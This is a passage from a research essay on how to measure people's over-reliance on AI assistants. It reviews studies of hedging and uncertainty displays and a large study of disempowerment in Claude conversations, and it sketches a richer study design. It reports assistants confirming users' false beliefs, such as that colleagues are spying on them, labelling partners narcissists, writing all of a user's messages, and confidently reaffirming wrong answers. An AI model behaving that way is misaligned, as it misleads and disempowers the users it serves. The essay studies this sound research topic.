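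With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements at almost the same rate. Those messages often just repeated the person's description, so they gave little sign that a placement was wrong. Naming the piece the model had actually chosen made mistakes much easier to notice, much as "6 p.m." in the assistant's reply helped Leila catch the wrong flight time.

Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew which placements were wrong, put them only on those, which no real assistant could do. When hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 29 of the 42 hedged placements were wrong and 13 were right. People who saw the hedges accepted those 13 right placements 49 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for people who didn't. Overall, these hedges did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right placements from wrong ones, compared with the description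 alone.

The study measured what people said they would do about someone else's puzzle, so the percentages may not apply to people filling in their own tax forms, though the underlying point probably does. A hedge reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance only if it appears mostly on wrong answers, and ordinary hedges don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones well. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of how models express uncertainty, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still have accepted many wrong answers.

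In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. The page also included links and a search tool, so the researchers could record when participants checked the answers in ways a chat log would miss.

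Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the assistant more. Scoring each step did not, but people searched the web and opened links less, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. More information about uncertainty can lead people to check less, but the three displays also looked very different (a bar, a diagram and a heat map), so the effects may not come from the level of detail alone.

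### What the disempowerment study counts

Experiments with prepared answers can't show how often people come to harm in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models sorted the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

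Sharma and colleagues call a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. A conversation seldom shows all of this, so they mainly counted conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead to disempowerment. In such a conversation, the assistant may confirm a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her, declare her partner a narcissist, or write every message she sends him.

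Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

They also counted *actualized* disempowerment, where the conversation contained evidence that the harm had happened. For example, a user might report confronting a supposed conspirator, or express regret at sending a message the assistant had drafted. They found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent.

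Neither figure is an over-reliance rate, because both are shares of conversations, most of which may contain no wrong answer. The categories also don't match over-reliance. If Ingrid copies a wrong deadline onto a form, she has over-relied, but her conversation might count as mild or not count at all. A user who lets Claude write all her messages to her boyfriend may count as a severe case even if nothing in the messages is false.

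Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they studied each conversation separately. Users may regret a message without coming back to say so, or may still believe a false story and so feel no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs that a user had adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a good rating is poor evidence that an answer did no harm.

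The model's sorting was also approximate. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that includes cases where the model chose "moderate" and a person chose "severe". The study is most useful for identifying what kinds of dependence occur and where they cluster.

### Combining recordings, an answer key and later behaviour

A stronger study would follow people like Ingrid through a real task. Besides the chat log, it would collect recordings of their screens and the room, an expert's verdict on each answer, and a record of what they did later.

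| Evidence available | What it adds | Wrong answers she seems to have acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log and number of errors | She doubted 29 answers, and 20 were wrong | Between 0 and 20 |
| Verdict on each answer | Only 8 of her doubts were about wrong answers | 12 |
| Screen recording | She looked up 5 of those 12 and dropped them | 7 |
| Later behaviour | She never used 3 of those 7, but did use 2 that she had doubted | 6 |

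Her over-reliance rate is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. The analyst would have put it at 60 per cent with only the log and the verdicts. In the two cases in the last row, she doubted the answer but didn't reject it. She might have asked "Are you sure?", received a confident yes and gone ahead.

The recordings also show what Ingrid had in front of her when an error went uncaught, whether she paused at the figure, and whether her brother said that the solicitor had told him something else. Conversation analysis would contribute most here, because the analyst could compare the 6 uncaught errors with the 14 that were caught. A recording can also become a docile text, since the analyst can replay it knowing how it ends. The analyst could limit this by stopping the recording before each of Ingrid's responses and writing down what she could have known by then.

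A click on a source shouldn't count as a successful check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the assistant's answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't, although the sources were generally accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

Watching people may also change what they do. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, but people are likely to check more when they have to explain themselves aloud. Ingrid might forget about a recorder that runs in the background for weeks, though her brother would also have to agree to it.

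Over-reliance is hard to study in practice because wrong answers can be rare. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, researchers need about 400 answers to collect 20 wrong ones. They can plant errors in an invented task, as the experiments did, but not in a real one such as somebody's tax return. Studying real tasks therefore requires many participants or a long study. Researchers would also have to decide when to warn a participant who is about to act on a serious mistake. Giving the warning is plainly right, even though it spoils the data.

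### Judging the answer without judging the user

An ethnomethodologist may object to using an answer key to mark Ingrid's answers wrong, because that judges her conduct by knowledge she didn't have at the time. Garfinkel didn't want sociologists to correct even a belief in witches. On this view, researchers who write of "over-reliance" are making the same judgment Weizenbaum made when he wrote of "delusion", but more politely.

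In the 1964 discussion of witches, the sociologist Talcott Parsons brought up a stick that looks bent when half under water. Physics explains why it isn't bent, and he worried that Garfinkel's approach would have trouble with such cases. Eisenmann and colleagues reply that physicists also reach their results by shared methods, so an ethnomethodologist can study both how the stick comes to look bent and how someone demonstrates that it is straight.

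This reply is compatible with using an answer key. People establish tax deadlines by shared methods too, and Ingrid asked because she wanted the date the tax office would enforce. An expert who marks the answer by the tax office's rules is therefore applying her own standard. Correctness mattered to Joanne as well, since she wouldn't have laughed otherwise.

The key also can't be used to check Ingrid's reasoning, only the answer. She may have had good grounds for believing a wrong date, as Garfinkel's students had for believing in their counsellor. To assess the answers and her reasoning separately, one person can mark the answers without seeing how she responded, while another analyses her responses without seeing the marks. They would combine their results only at the end, which also protects the analysis from hindsight.

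The objection is stronger where users and experts share no such standard. If Ingrid asks whether her brother is being greedy about the house, no office can judge whether the assistant's answer is correct. An analyst can describe how she responded to the answer and what she said to her brother that evening, but should leave the answer out of both rates.
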